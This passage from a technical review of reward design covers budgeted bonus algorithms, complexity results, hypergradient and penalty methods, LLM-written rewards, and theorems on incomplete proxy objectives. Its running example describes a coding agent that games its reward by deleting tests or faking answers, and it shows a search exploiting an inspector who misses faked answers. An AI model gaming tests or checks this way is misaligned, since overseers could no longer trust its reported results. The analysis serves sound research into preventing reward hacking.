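where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and k the largest number of states that can follow any one state. Halving α therefore multiplies the time by eight.

STAR works backward from the ends of the tree, recording for each state the best utility the designer can get from each possible share of the budget. This works because the smallest bonus that gets the agent to take a worse action just compensates it for the loss. The agent ends up exactly as well off as it was without the bonus, so a bonus late in the tree doesn't change the bonus needed for an earlier action. STAR may overspend because it rounds each bonus up to a whole number of small budget units.

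The second algorithm, DFAR, handles deterministic problems with a fixed number of steps H, where different paths may reach the same state. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and DFAR rounds them to multiples of a small number ε. With a budget of B + Hε, it guarantees a utility within Hε of the best possible with budget B. If the rewards are already multiples of ε, it finds the exact optimum within the original budget. For each state, DFAR lists the pairs of agent value and designer value that the rest of a path can produce, and discards any pair that another pair beats. Rounding keeps the list short. At the start state, it picks the pair with the highest designer value among those whose agent value is within B of the highest.

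Ben-Porat and colleagues tested DFAR on 10,000 random problems, each small enough to check every path by brute force (five steps with ten actions per step, or 100,000 paths). On average, DFAR did better than its guarantee at every level of rounding they tried. With five steps and ε = 0.01, the guarantee already limits both the extra budget and the lost utility to 0.05.

The extra budget matters more than its size suggests. A designer with a strict limit can run either algorithm on a slightly smaller budget, but the guarantee is then relative to the best plan for that smaller budget. Because the designer's utility changes in jumps, that plan may be much worse than the best plan for the full budget. In the coding example, cutting an optimistic designer's budget from 8 to 7.99 changes the agent's behavior under the best plan from honest work to a hack.

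### Keeping an agent away from forbidden actions

A designer may care less about which policy the agent follows than about which actions it avoids. *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design* (Banihashem, Singla and colleagues, 2022) studies a designer who has a list of forbidden actions for each state, such as steps toward a cliff edge. The designer may raise or lower any reward but wants to change the original reward function as little as possible, measured by the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under the new rewards, every policy within ε of the optimum must avoid the forbidden actions in the states it visits, so the designer doesn't depend on favorable tie-breaking.

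The full problem also values good performance under the original reward, but it is hard even without that term. For any constant p between 0 and 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish problems with a minimum cost of at most ξ from problems with a minimum cost above

$$\xi \cdot \sqrt{(|S|\,|A|)^{1-p}}.$$

Unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, no fast algorithm can guarantee a cost within this factor of the minimum. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, the factor is about 63 when p = 0.1 and approaches 100 as p approaches 0. Changing all 10,000 rewards by some amount has 100 times the cost of changing one reward by that amount. The theorem describes how the worst case grows with the size of the problem, so these numbers only indicate the scale. By contrast, STAR can get as close to the budget as the designer has time for.

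The proof uses exact cover, the problem of deciding whether a list of triples drawn from 3k elements includes k triples that together contain every element exactly once. Banihashem and colleagues build an MDP with one state for each element and one for each triple. From an element, the agent can take a forbidden action or move to any triple that contains the element. At first these moves don't beat the forbidden action by the required margin, but raising the reward at a triple by 1 fixes this for all three of its elements. The designer can't just raise the reward at every triple, because another state has a forbidden action that leads to a random triple, and this action becomes too attractive once the increases total much more than k.

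With six elements and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the designer can raise the rewards for the first and third triples, at a cost of √2. If {5, 6, 1} replaces {4, 5, 6}, covering all six elements takes all three triples, one more than allowed. The designer then has to change rewards at the other states instead, which costs far more because the MDP contains many copies of them. A fast algorithm that could reliably tell low-cost cases from high-cost ones would solve the puzzle.

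### Why one target is easier than many

Forcing the agent to follow one particular policy is computationally easier than ruling out a few bad actions, even though it sounds more demanding. Once the designer has chosen a target policy, the requirement that its action in a given state beat another action is a linear inequality in the rewards and the resulting values. Finding the smallest change that satisfies these inequalities is a convex optimization problem, which standard methods solve quickly. Banihashem and colleagues use this approach to get an approximate solution with a bound on how far it is from optimal.

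When the designer only rules out actions, any admissible policy may end up optimal for the agent. There can be exponentially many such policies, each optimal in its own region of rewards, and the designer must find the point in any of these regions that is closest to the original rewards. Accepting any admissible policy can allow a smaller change to the rewards, but it makes the smallest change harder to find.

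The same distinction appears in the bonus problem. Ben-Porat and colleagues show that with an unlimited budget, the designer can aim for its favorite policy. In each state, the bonus makes up for what the agent loses by taking the designer's preferred action instead of its usual one. With a limited budget, the hard part is deciding which policy to aim for.

Choosing a target is also easy when actions do not affect transitions, because the designer can treat each state separately and aim for the admissible action with the highest original reward. Suppose a forbidden action has a reward of 10, two admissible actions have rewards of 6 and 3, and the best admissible action must exceed the forbidden one by 2. Lowering the forbidden action's reward to 4 changes the rewards by 6, and so does raising the best admissible action's reward to 12. Lowering the forbidden reward to 7 and raising the admissible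 one to 9 gives the smallest change, a Euclidean distance of √18, or about 4.24. Banihashem and colleagues give a formula of this kind for every state. The gap must be larger in states the agent seldom visits, because the margin ε applies to the policy's overall score.

No such formula works when actions affect transitions, because a reward in one state changes the value of every action that leads there. In the exact-cover construction, a single reward increase corrects the agent's choice at three elements but also raises the value of a forbidden action elsewhere.

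### Bilevel problems in general

Reward design is hard partly because even simple bilevel problems are hard. In a bilevel linear program, the designer and the agent each optimize a linear objective under linear constraints. Either problem alone is easy, but together they are NP-complete. *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) proves that this remains true when the designer controls a single number. The result extends to a pricing problem, which is closer to reward design because a price directly changes what the other party wants. Limiting the designer to one penalty therefore does not by itself make the problem easy.

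Whole-number choices, such as whether to take an action at all, can make matters worse. Sugishita and Carvalho (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Bilevel Integer Linear Programming*, prove that the general problem is complete for a class called Σ₂ᵖ, settling a question that had been open for over 40 years. This class covers questions of the form "is there a choice such that, for every reply, some easily checked condition holds?" Their results and earlier ones give the following picture, in which "polynomial" means that a fast algorithm exists:

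| What stays fixed as the problem grows | Continuous choices | Whole-number choices |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of designer's variables | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Number of agent's variables | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Number of variables in total | Polynomial | Polynomial |

Limiting the agent's options reduces the difficulty much more than limiting the designer's. The step from NP to Σ₂ᵖ also matters in practice because commercial solvers handle many NP-complete problems well, but *Completeness in the Polynomial Hierarchy for many natural Problems* (2023) reports that they have much less success with Σ₂ᵖ problems. *An Exact Algorithm for Mixed-Integer Bilevel Stochastic Problem* (2026) gives one reason: no general method can rewrite a Σ₂ᵖ-hard problem as a single ordinary integer program of manageable size unless the two classes are equal,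 which few researchers believe. Bonus design in an MDP stays in NP because, given a proposed target policy, a computer can quickly find the smallest budget that would induce it and compare that with the budget available. This check would no longer be quick if finding the agent's best response were NP-hard.

The best reward or penalty can be hard to find even when the objectives are smooth. Suppose an agent chooses an effort w between 0 and 1 and earns xw, where the designer sets x. This formula is smooth, but the agent's effort jumps from 0 to 1 as x rises past zero. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024) prove in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming* that smooth bilevel problems can reproduce almost any pattern of jumps, and that bilevel problems built from polynomials are Σ₂ᵖ-hard. Bilevel problems can be hard even when the agent's problem is convex, as it is in the effort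 example.

Strong convexity helps because the agent then has a single best response that changes smoothly with the designer's choice. KL regularization has this effect on a language model, because the probabilities in the formula for its best response change gradually with the reward. A designer can then improve the reward in small steps, though the result may still be only locally best.

### When the designer also acts

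In a stochastic game, the leader acts in the environment alongside the follower instead of only setting rewards. If each player chooses once from a short list, the leader can quickly find its best commitment by considering each follower response in turn, as in the coding example. *On Dynamic Programming Theory for Leader-Follower Stochastic Games* (Dibangoye, Le Marre and colleagues, 2025) proves that finding the best commitment over many steps is NP-hard if the leader must use a fixed rule that depends only on the current state.

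Working backward from the end, as STAR does, can also fail in these games. In the centipede game, two players take turns choosing whether to end the game and take the larger share of a growing pot or let it continue. A leader that reasons backward stops at once and earns 1, however long the game could last. If the leader commits to continuing later, the follower has a reason to continue now. In a six-step game, the leader earned 4.67 with the method of Dibangoye and colleagues, which tracks the follower's possible responses to the whole plan. STAR avoids this problem because its bonuses don't change the agent's value at any state, so later decisions don't affect earlier ones.

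Small changes to the rules can also make a problem easier. Ben-Porat's designer knows everything about the MDP and still faces an NP-hard problem. An efficient algorithm exists for the version in *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024), even though the designer there cannot see the agent's actions and can only pay for outcomes. The algorithm uses a compact summary of the history, and its result needs only a small correction to give the agent the right incentives.

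### Worst cases and actual designs

NP-hardness means that no fast algorithm is likely to solve every instance, though some instances may be easier. Few real tasks resemble the exact-cover MDP, which has many copies of carefully balanced states. A designer with a few candidate policies can still check them all, and a method with no guarantee may work well on a larger problem.

Both main results also depend on a restriction. Ben-Porat's designer has a budget, and Banihashem's must stay close to the original reward. Without such a restriction, a designer who knows the true utility can give it to a perfect optimizer as its reward. But restrictions are common in practice, because bonuses may cost money and large changes to a reward that already works may introduce new faults.

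The results can also understate the difficulty. "Fast" here means polynomial in the number of states, which helps only if there are few enough states to list. If each state is the text written so far, a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can reach about 10⁴⁷ states in ten tokens. STAR and DFAR both visit every state, so neither could run on such a problem without changes.

Banihashem and colleagues also assume that the designer can list the forbidden actions for every state. This is reasonable for a cliff edge, but the designer of the coding agent would have left hack B off the list, and even a perfect solver would not have added it.

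## How are good rewards found in practice?

Engineers usually train a neural network by making many small changes, each in the direction that improves the result. A designer who tries this with rewards soon gets stuck, because the designer's utility changes in jumps. Suppose the coding agent has only two options, honest work (reward 5, true utility 6) and deleting the tests (hack A, reward 10, true utility −10). A perfect optimizer deletes the tests at a penalty of 4.99 and works honestly at 5.01. At any penalty other than 5, a small enough change has no effect, so the slope of the designer's utility is zero and doesn't show whether to raise or lower the penalty.

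### Smoothing the agent's response

Most practical methods assume an agent that randomizes a little. Entropy regularization adds λ times the entropy of the policy, a measure of its randomness, to what the agent maximizes. The agent's best response then gives each option a probability proportional to e^{reward/λ}, a rule called softmax. This is the formula for the KL-regularized language model, with a base model that treats all options alike. If p is the penalty on hack A, the probability q of honest work and the designer's average utility U are

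$$q = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(5-p)/\lambda}}, \qquad U = 6q - 10(1-q) = 16q - 10.$$

| Penalty on A | U, perfect optimizer | U, λ = 0.1 | U, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | −10.00 | −9.89 |
| 4 | −10 | −10.00 | −5.70 |
| 5 | 6 or −10 (tie) | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| 6 | 6 | 6.00 | 1.70 |

With λ = 1, every increase in the penalty helps at least slightly. The slope of U is 0.11 at a penalty of 0 and 4 at a penalty of 5. With λ = 0.1, the agent behaves almost like a perfect optimizer, but the slope at a penalty of 0 is about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, which is too small to use in practice. A large λ gives the designer a usable slope but describes an agent that is further from optimal. With λ = 1, the agent still deletes the tests 27% of the time at a penalty of 6.

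The slope is more informative once hack B (reward 8, true utility −20) is back among the options. With λ = 1 and no penalties, the agent chooses A 88% of the time and B 12% of the time, so the average utility is −11.1. As in the language model example, raising an option's reward helps whenever its utility is above the average. A's utility of −10 is above −11.1, so a designer following the slope would penalize B but not A. Once the penalty on B passes about 2.5, the average rises above −10, and penalizing A helps too. Following the slope therefore avoids the mistake of penalizing only A, provided that the designer knows about B and how bad it is.

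### Differentiating through the best response

For larger problems, the designer needs a general way to calculate this slope. Let x be the quantities the designer controls, such as the size of a penalty, and θ the parameters of the agent's policy. The agent maximizes J(θ, x), and θ*(x) is its best response. At a smooth maximum, the slope of J in θ is zero:

$$J_\theta(\theta^*(x), x) = 0.$$

Subscripts here mean derivatives. The equation holds for every x, so its left side stays at zero as x changes, and its total derivative with respect to x must also be zero. That gives

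$$J_{\theta\theta}\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} + J_{\theta x} = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{dU}{dx} = U_\theta\,\frac{d\theta^*}{dx} = -\,U_\theta\, J_{\theta\theta}^{-1} J_{\theta x}.$$

This technique is called implicit differentiation because it finds how the best response changes with x without needing a formula for it. Researchers call the result the hypergradient. If x also affects the designer's objective directly, for instance because bonuses cost money, the hypergradient includes an extra term for that effect.

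In the two-option example, q corresponds to θ and p to x. The agent's curvature J_qq is −λ/(q(1 − q)), the cross term J_qp is 1, and U_q is 16. The slope is therefore 16q(1 − q)/λ, which is 4 at a penalty of 5 with λ = 1, as before. When λ = 0, the curvature is zero, so the jump appears in the formula as division by zero.

The second derivatives are the practical obstacle. For a policy with a million parameters, J_θθ (the Hessian) has 10¹² entries, and the formula includes its inverse. Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023) use this formula in *PARL* for rewards learned from preferences, where the designer's data come from the behavior that the current reward produces. They assume that the best response is unique and that the agent's objective satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, which requires the slope to be steep wherever the objective is far from its best value. They also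 assume that all the derivatives are known exactly, although a real designer would have to estimate them from samples.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots that had to walk, open a door or press a button. It needed up to 63% fewer samples than earlier methods. PEBBLE, one of those methods, still could not open the door at a point in training when the new method could. The preferences came from a program that had access to the true reward and was designed to make some mistakes, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with preferences from real people.

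### When the first-order condition selects the wrong contract

Economists have long used the equation J_θ = 0 as a shortcut. They require only that the slope of a worker's payoff with respect to effort be zero, rather than that the effort be the worker's best response to a contract. This first-order approach turns two nested problems into one ordinary problem with an equation as a constraint. But the slope is also zero at a minimum and at a peak that is not the highest, so an effort level that satisfies the equation may not be the worker's best response.

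The economist James Mirrlees showed how badly this can go wrong in *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour*, written in 1975 and published in 1999. In his example, the designer sets x and the agent then picks z to maximize

$$x\,e^{-(z+1)^2} + e^{-(z-1)^2}.$$

This curve has a peak of height about x near z = −1 and another of height about 1 near z = 1. The designer wants x close to 2 and z close to 1, so the designer's loss is (x − 2)² + (z − 1)².

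| | x | z the designer expects | z the agent picks | Designer's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order approach | 1.99 | 0.895 | −0.98 | 3.92 (expected 0.01) |
| True optimum | 1 | 0.957 | 0.957 | 1.00 |

With x = 1.99, z = 0.895 satisfies the first-order condition and is a local peak, where the agent gets 1.04. But the agent gets 2.01 at the other peak, so it chooses that one. The designer can get z near 1 only by keeping x at or below 1. The true optimum is at x = 1, where the peaks are equally high, so it also relies on the agent breaking the tie in the designer's favor. The first-order approach cannot find this optimum even as a local solution, because increasing x slightly along the same peak always seems to reduce the loss.

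The shortcut is safe when the agent's objective has a single peak. In 1985, William Rogerson published conditions under which it is valid for standard employment contracts. A neural network's training objective generally does not meet such conditions. The hypergradient describes how the agent's current peak shifts when the reward changes slightly, but not whether another peak has become higher. A designer who has tuned a reward this way should therefore train a fresh agent on it and check that the new agent behaves like the original.

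### Methods without second derivatives

*Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) avoids the Hessian by using an agent that plans a fixed number of steps ahead. The planner uses the reward to score the available actions, and a softmax turns the scores into action probabilities. Both steps are differentiable, and computing the derivative takes about as much work as planning. The method can therefore improve the reward at every step of the agent's life, scaling each change by what the designer actually receives. The agent doesn't have to find a best response, so the method suits the bounded agents for which the optimal reward problem was invented.

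Sorg and colleagues used the corridors with worms again, with the worm visible and never more than six steps away. At every planning depth below six, agents that adapted their reward ate more worms than agents that kept the designer's reward. When the reward could take a separate value for each observation and action, agents of every depth approached the best possible result. With a reward that had only a few terms, for eating and for novelty, agents approached that result faster at depths 3 to 5 but fell short of it at lower depths.

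The method also compensated for a planner whose model omitted the walls between the corridors. For any table of action scores C that would produce the desired behavior, there is a reward that makes even a planner with a wrong model T arrive at those scores:

$$R(o,a) = C(o,a) - \gamma \sum_{o'} T(o' \mid o,a)\,\max_{a'} C(o',a').$$

Here o is the agent's observation and o′ is the next one. Planning adds back exactly what the second term subtracts. Agents with the wrong model eventually reached the best result, but they took over ten times as long, and those that planned further ahead learned more slowly.

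Thoma, Pasztor and colleagues (2024), in *Contextual Bilevel Reinforcement Learning for Incentive Alignment*, keep the assumption that the agent finds a best response, but add entropy regularization so that this response is a softmax. Its derivative then has a simple form:

$$\frac{d\pi(a \mid s)}{dx} = \frac{1}{\lambda}\,\pi(a \mid s)\,\frac{\partial A(s,a)}{\partial x}.$$

The advantage A(s, a) is how much better action a is than the policy's average in state s. In the coding example, one more unit of penalty lowers the reward for hack A by 1 and the average reward by 1 − q. The advantage of honest work therefore rises by 1 − q, and its probability rises by q(1 − q)/λ, which matches the result from implicit differentiation. In an MDP, the designer can estimate the derivative of the advantage by watching the agent and adding up how much the reward at each step would change with x. The designer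 only needs to know that the agent ends up close to its best response, not how it learns.

If the designer controls the agent's training, a method from Thoma and colleagues can greatly reduce the number of training steps needed. It usually stops training early but occasionally lets it run long, then gives the rare long runs extra weight so that the average is the same as if every run had been long. The expected number of steps falls from roughly K·2^K to roughly K², where a larger K means a more accurate answer. For K = 10, it falls from about 10,000 to 100, ignoring constant factors, but the estimates are noisier.

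### "Penalty-based" methods

Shen, Yang and Chen (2024), in *Principled Penalty-based Methods for Bilevel Reinforcement Learning and RLHF*, take another route. "Penalty" in their title refers to a solution technique. It is a term in the designer's own calculation, and the agent never receives it. A penalty-based algorithm can just as well design a reward made up entirely of bonuses. The technique replaces the two nested problems with a single one:

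$$\max_{x,\,\theta}\;\; U(\theta) \;-\; w\,\Big[\max_{\theta'} J(\theta', x) - J(\theta, x)\Big].$$

The bracket measures how far the policy θ falls short of the agent's best response, and the weight w scales the penalty for this shortfall. The larger w is, the closer θ has to be to what the agent would do.

The designer can estimate the slope in x by comparing an agent that maximizes J with one that maximizes J + U/w, which leans slightly toward what the designer wants. The slope is approximately w times the difference between the effects of x on their rewards, which involves no second derivatives. In the two-option example with λ = 1 and a penalty of 5, the first agent works honestly with probability 0.5. With w = 10, the second agent does so with probability 0.832, which gives an estimate of 10 × 0.332 = 3.32. With w = 100, the estimate is 3.99, close to the true value of 4. But a large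 w also multiplies any sampling error in the comparison.

An algorithm of this kind can also report a result that the agent won't deliver. Utilities in the coding example are at most 20 in absolute value, so by a bound from Shen and colleagues, a weight of 400 is enough to keep the shortfall to about 0.1. Suppose the agent is a perfect optimizer and the budget for penalties on A and B is 7.96, slightly less than the 8 needed for a tie. Penalties of 4.98 and 2.98 leave both hacks with a reward of 5.02, which is only 0.02 more than the reward for honest work. The algorithm subtracts 400 × 0.02 = 8 from the utility of 6 for honest work and gets −2, which is better than the −10 for leaving the agent on hack A. It therefore reports honest work, although the agent would actually hack. Entropy regularization reduces this danger, because a policy that is nearly optimal for the agent must then also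 be close to the agent's actual response.

In 10 randomly generated games with 100 states, the leader did better with this method than when each player followed its own gradient. On Atari games with simulated human preferences, the method did about as well as the standard approach on Seaquest and better on BeamRider and Ms. Pac-Man.

### What the guarantees cover

Two later papers give bounds on how much data such methods need. Gaur, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *On the Sample Complexity Bounds of Bilevel Reinforcement Learning*, proved the first bound for continuous states and actions, using a penalty-based method. The number of samples it needs to reach an accuracy of ε grows roughly as 1/ε³. Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, reduced this to 1/ε² by using the softmax formula, which avoids the choice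 between a biased slope and a noisy one. Making the error ten times smaller then takes about 100 times as many samples, instead of 1,000.

| Method | How it finds the slope | Main assumptions | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorg and colleagues | Differentiates the planner | Fixed model, no exact ties along the way | Settles at a stable point, usually a local optimum |
| Chakraborty and colleagues | Implicit differentiation with the Hessian | Unique best response, PL condition, exact derivatives | Squared slope falls as 1/T after T updates of the reward |
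| Shen and colleagues | Penalty on the agent's shortfall | Finite states, smooth objectives, accurate solver for the agent | Number of updates grows roughly as w/ε |
| Thoma and colleagues | Softmax formula, from samples | Finite states, entropy regularization, agent near its best response | Squared slope falls as 1/√T |
| Gaur and colleagues | Penalty on the agent's shortfall | PL condition on the penalized objective | About 1/ε³ samples |
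| Saxena and colleagues | Approximate softmax formula | Policy network can nearly represent the softmax | About 1/ε² samples, plus an error from the network's limits |

The rates are not directly comparable. Thoma's looks slower than Chakraborty's mainly because it allows for noise in the estimated slope, and with exact slopes, the two rates would match. Most of these methods are guaranteed only to reach a point where the slope is close to zero, which may be a mediocre local optimum. This limit is expected, since finding the best reward is NP-hard in several versions of the problem.

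Thoma and colleagues built a test in which the designer can get stuck at a local optimum. An agent crosses a grid of four rooms to reach one of two goals, each equally likely. The designer can impose penalties of up to 0.2 to steer the agent through a marked cell, but the penalties it uses count against its own objective. The shortest path to one goal already passes through the right room. For the other goal, the designer has to block the direct route entirely, which takes a large total penalty, so using hardly any penalties is a local optimum.

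In the setting the researchers highlight, their method scored 0.91, against 0.58 for an earlier method that computes the slope exactly and 0.59 for one that estimates it by trial changes. Neither of those methods ever blocked the direct route. The researchers attribute their own method's escape to noise in its slope estimates. Across all nine settings, though, their method was clearly ahead in two, and the exact method was slightly ahead in five.

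### Learning how far to trust a hint

Designers often have a rough idea of how to do a task and add a bonus for following it. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) uses an outer loop to set how much such a bonus counts. The designer supplies a primary reward r_p, which is trusted but often sparse, and an auxiliary reward r_aux, which may be wrong. The agent's reward is the sum of r_p times one weight, r_aux times another, and a bonus or penalty learned for each state and action. Both weights can vary by state. The outer loop adjusts the weights and the learned term so that the trained agent earns as much primary reward as possible. It also adjusts the agent's discount factor, with a preference for low values, which favors rewards that give prompt feedback. The method uses implicit differentiation and approximates the effect of the inverse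 Hessian by multiplying a vector by the Hessian several times. It never stores the Hessian, so the computing resources it needs grow only in proportion to the number of parameters.

In CartPole, a cart has to keep a pole balanced. The auxiliary reward gave a bonus for copying either a good policy or a very bad one:

| How the agent's reward uses the bonus | Bonus for copying a good policy | Bonus for copying a bad policy |
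|---|---|---|
| Learned weights | 487.2 | 475.5 |
| Simple addition | 498.9 | 9.0 |
| Potential-based formula | 9.0 | 500.0 |

Simple addition works slightly better than the learned weights when the advice is good, but it fails completely when the advice is bad. The learned weights prevent that failure.

The potential-based formula seems to reverse the effect of the advice. Ng and colleagues proved their guarantee only for potentials that depend on the state alone, but this bonus also depended on the action. If the agent earns a bonus b by copying the good policy at every step, the formula adds γb − b each time, which is negative because γ is below 1. The formula therefore discourages the agent from following advice, whether good or bad. The score of 500 is a lucky result of using the formula where it doesn't apply.

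In a grid where reaching the goal gave a reward of 100 and each visit to the center gave an auxiliary reward of 50, an agent could keep collecting reward by circling the center. The outer loop gave the auxiliary reward a negative weight, so the agent lost reward for entering the center. In a harder task, a simulated cheetah runs forward and receives a small penalty for effort. When Gupta and colleagues made the penalty four times as large, only the agents with learned weights still made progress.

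The outer loop can correct r_aux because it evaluates the result using r_p, but it would not detect an error in r_p itself. If the primary reward for the coding agent were the number of tests passed, the outer loop would treat a bonus for honest work as a bad auxiliary reward and remove its influence.

### Letting a language model write the reward

All these methods need a reward with adjustable numbers in it. A designer can instead treat the process as a black box by writing a reward as computer code, training an agent on it, scoring the agent, and trying again. In *Eureka* (2023), Ma, Liang and colleagues used the language model GPT-4 to write the rewards. GPT-4 received a description of the task and the source code of the simulated environment, and wrote 16 candidate rewards. The system trained an agent on each and scored the agents with a separate measure of success. It then gave GPT-4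 the best candidate, along with statistics on how each part of that reward had changed during training, and asked for improved versions. A run had five rounds, or 80 trained agents.

The resulting rewards beat those written by human experts on 83% of 29 simulated robot tasks, with an average improvement of 52%. Many bore little resemblance to the experts' rewards, and a few were negatively correlated with them yet worked better. These differences make the rewards hard to check by reading them.

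This kind of search needs no derivatives, so it works despite ties and jumps, and the agent can use any learning algorithm. It also trains every agent on the actual candidate reward, which avoids Mirrlees's problem. But it requires a full training run for every candidate and isn't guaranteed to find even a local optimum.

*Eureka* also needs a formula that measures success, which is easy to write for a robot that has to run fast but not for one that has to drive well. In *REvolve* (2025), Hazra and colleagues instead had people compare the behavior of the trained agents, and used their judgments to decide which reward programs the language model would develop further. They applied the method to driving, humanoid walking and handling objects.

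### The measure in the outer loop

When there is no formula for utility, the search can optimize human judgments instead. But any outer loop finds a reward that does well on the designer's measure of utility, whether or not that measure is right. Most of the experiments here could not reveal such an error, because the researchers started with a true reward. They used the Atari game score and the number of worms eaten both to guide the search and to judge the result.

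Suppose an inspector of the coding agent's work always notices deleted tests but never notices faked answers. The inspector records a utility of −10 for hack A and 6 for both honest work and hack B. An outer loop that uses these figures scores a reward that produces honest work the same as one that produces hack B. If faked answers also look a little tidier and the inspector gives them a 7, the search will settle on hack B, and a better algorithm will only reach that result sooner.

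An independent check, such as the second reward model that Wang and colleagues used to score their language model's answers, can expose this. The designer has to keep that check out of the search. If the designer tries many rewards and keeps the one that does best on the check, the check becomes part of the outer objective, and the search can exploit its errors too.

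## Why does a fixed, incomplete objective end up costing the designer?

A designer's measure of success often leaves something out, as the thermostat's reward leaves out the heating bill. The omission does no harm if the agent has no reason to sacrifice what was left out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows when an agent will sacrifice it, and when the loss outweighs everything gained elsewhere.

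### Attributes and a limited resource

The model describes the world with L numbers, s = (s₁, …, s_L), one for each attribute the designer cares about. The true utility U(s) rises with every attribute. A state is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with every attribute. At the limit C(s) = 0, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute i also has a minimum value b_i.

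The designer can include only J of the L attributes in the proxy, where J < L. The proxy rises with each attribute it includes and does not depend on the others. The agent starts from some feasible state and keeps moving until the proxy is as high as the limit allows.

Two attributes are enough to see what happens. Let the true utility be U = 2 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂), the constraint s₁ + s₂ ≤ 0, the start (−1, 1) and the proxy s₁. An agent that wastes nothing raises s₁ by 1 and lowers s₂ by 1 with each unit of movement. After t units, the utility is

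$$U = 2 - e^{1-t} - e^{t-1} = 2 - 2\cosh(t-1).$$

| t | State | Sensitivity of s₁ | Sensitivity of s₂ | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (−1, 1) | 2.72 | 0.37 | −1.09 |
| 1 | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | (1, −1) | 0.37 | 2.72 | −1.09 |
| 4 | (3, −3) | 0.05 | 20.1 | −18.1 |

The sensitivity of an attribute is the utility gained per unit of resource moved into it, or (∂U/∂sᵢ)/(∂C/∂sᵢ). At the start, s₁ is scarce and s₂ plentiful, so the exchange that the proxy rewards also benefits the designer. By t = 1, the two attributes have equal sensitivity. The agent keeps making the same exchange, and by t = 4 each further unit exchanged loses the designer about 400 times as much utility as it gains.

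### The two theorems

Theorem 1 describes where the agent ends up. If its path converges to a state s*, every unmentioned attribute k is at its floor there:

$$s^*_k = b_k.$$

Every attribute the proxy omits must be at its floor at s*, the end of the path. If one were still above its floor, the agent could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

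An attribute at its floor is not necessarily a disaster. Theorem 2 gives the condition under which it becomes one. For every utility level u, the set

$$\{s : C(s) \le 0 \ \text{ and } \ U(s) \ge u\}$$

must be compact, which here means that it includes its boundary and does not extend forever in any direction. The set ignores the floors. In the example, the states worth at least −18.1 all have both attributes between about −3 and 3, and every other level gives a bounded set too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this condition holds if and only if, for every u, every proxy with missing attributes and every unmentioned attribute k, there is a number B such that a floor b_k below B leaves the designer with a utility of at most u.

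Compactness leads to harm because it guarantees that, for any u, some state has the highest proxy score among all states with utility at least u. If the floor of attribute k is low enough, the agent can lower k from that state and raise an attribute in the proxy. The new state scores higher than every state with utility at least u, so its own utility must be below u. An agent that maximizes the proxy ends at a state that scores at least as high as this new one, so its final utility is also below u. In the example, any floor for s₂ below about −4.6 guarantees a final utility below −100.

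For the converse, suppose the set is not compact for some u. Then some attribute can rise or fall forever while utility keeps returning to at least u, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that rewards movement in that direction. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a simple case with the constraint x + y ≤ 5, a true utility of x + 2y and the proxy y. Each unit the agent moves from x to y raises the designer's utility by 1, no matter how many it has already moved. Compactness rules out such cases. It holds, for instance, when U and C are sums of separate terms for each attribute, each sensitivity shrinks toward zero as its attribute grows, and each extra unit of an attribute uses at least some minimum amount of resource.

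### How far the missing attribute can fall

Under the theorem, any level of harm can be reached if the floor is low enough, but for a given floor the harm is limited and may be zero. If s₂ cannot fall below 0, the agent stops at t = 1, the best feasible state. A floor of −0.5 leaves the designer at −0.26, still better than the start, while a floor of −5 leads to −146.

Neth raises this objection to using the theorem as a general argument against proxies, and it applies to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own example of a system that recommends content. The system's designers value ad revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. In simulations, true utility rose at first but eventually fell below its starting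 level, whichever two attributes the proxy contained. However, the square of an attribute increases with the attribute only above zero, so the example fits the theorem's assumptions only if no attribute can become negative. With floors of 0, an agent that maximizes the sum of revenue and engagement brings each to about 7.1 and the other two attributes to 0, for a total utility of 14.1. This is a loss if the system starts at (3, 3, 6, 6), where utility is 18, but a gain if it starts at (2, 2, 4, 4), where utility is 12.

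Neth also points out that compactness excludes any utility with a lower limit, although proxies can do serious damage under such utilities too. For example, replacing the utility in the two-attribute example with 1/(1 + e^(−U)) ranks all states the same way but keeps their values between 0 and 1. Compactness then fails, but the designer still loses almost all utility, going from 0.25 at the start to about 0.00000001 at t = 4, while the best state is worth 0.5. Neth prefers to assume that in the designer's best feasible state, the unmentioned attributes are not all at their floors. Combined with Theorem 1, this implies that the agent's final state is worse than the best one, which is a weaker conclusion than unlimited harm but doesn't require assuming very low floors.

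### Adding the missing attribute

A designer who notices that s₂ has collapsed will naturally add it to the proxy. But Theorem 2 covers every proxy with J < L, so it also applies to the patched proxy if any attribute is still missing.

Give the example a third attribute, so that U = 3 − e^(−s₁) − e^(−s₂) − e^(−s₃) and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ ≤ 0. The start is (−1, 1, 0), again worth −1.09, and s₂ can fall to −3. Suppose that the designer values the attributes in the proxy correctly. The final utility then depends on what the proxy mentions and how far s₃ can fall:

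| Attributes in the proxy | s₃ can fall to −3 | s₃ can fall to −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| s₁ | −37.2 | −18.8 |
| s₁ and s₂ | −17.5 | −0.21 |
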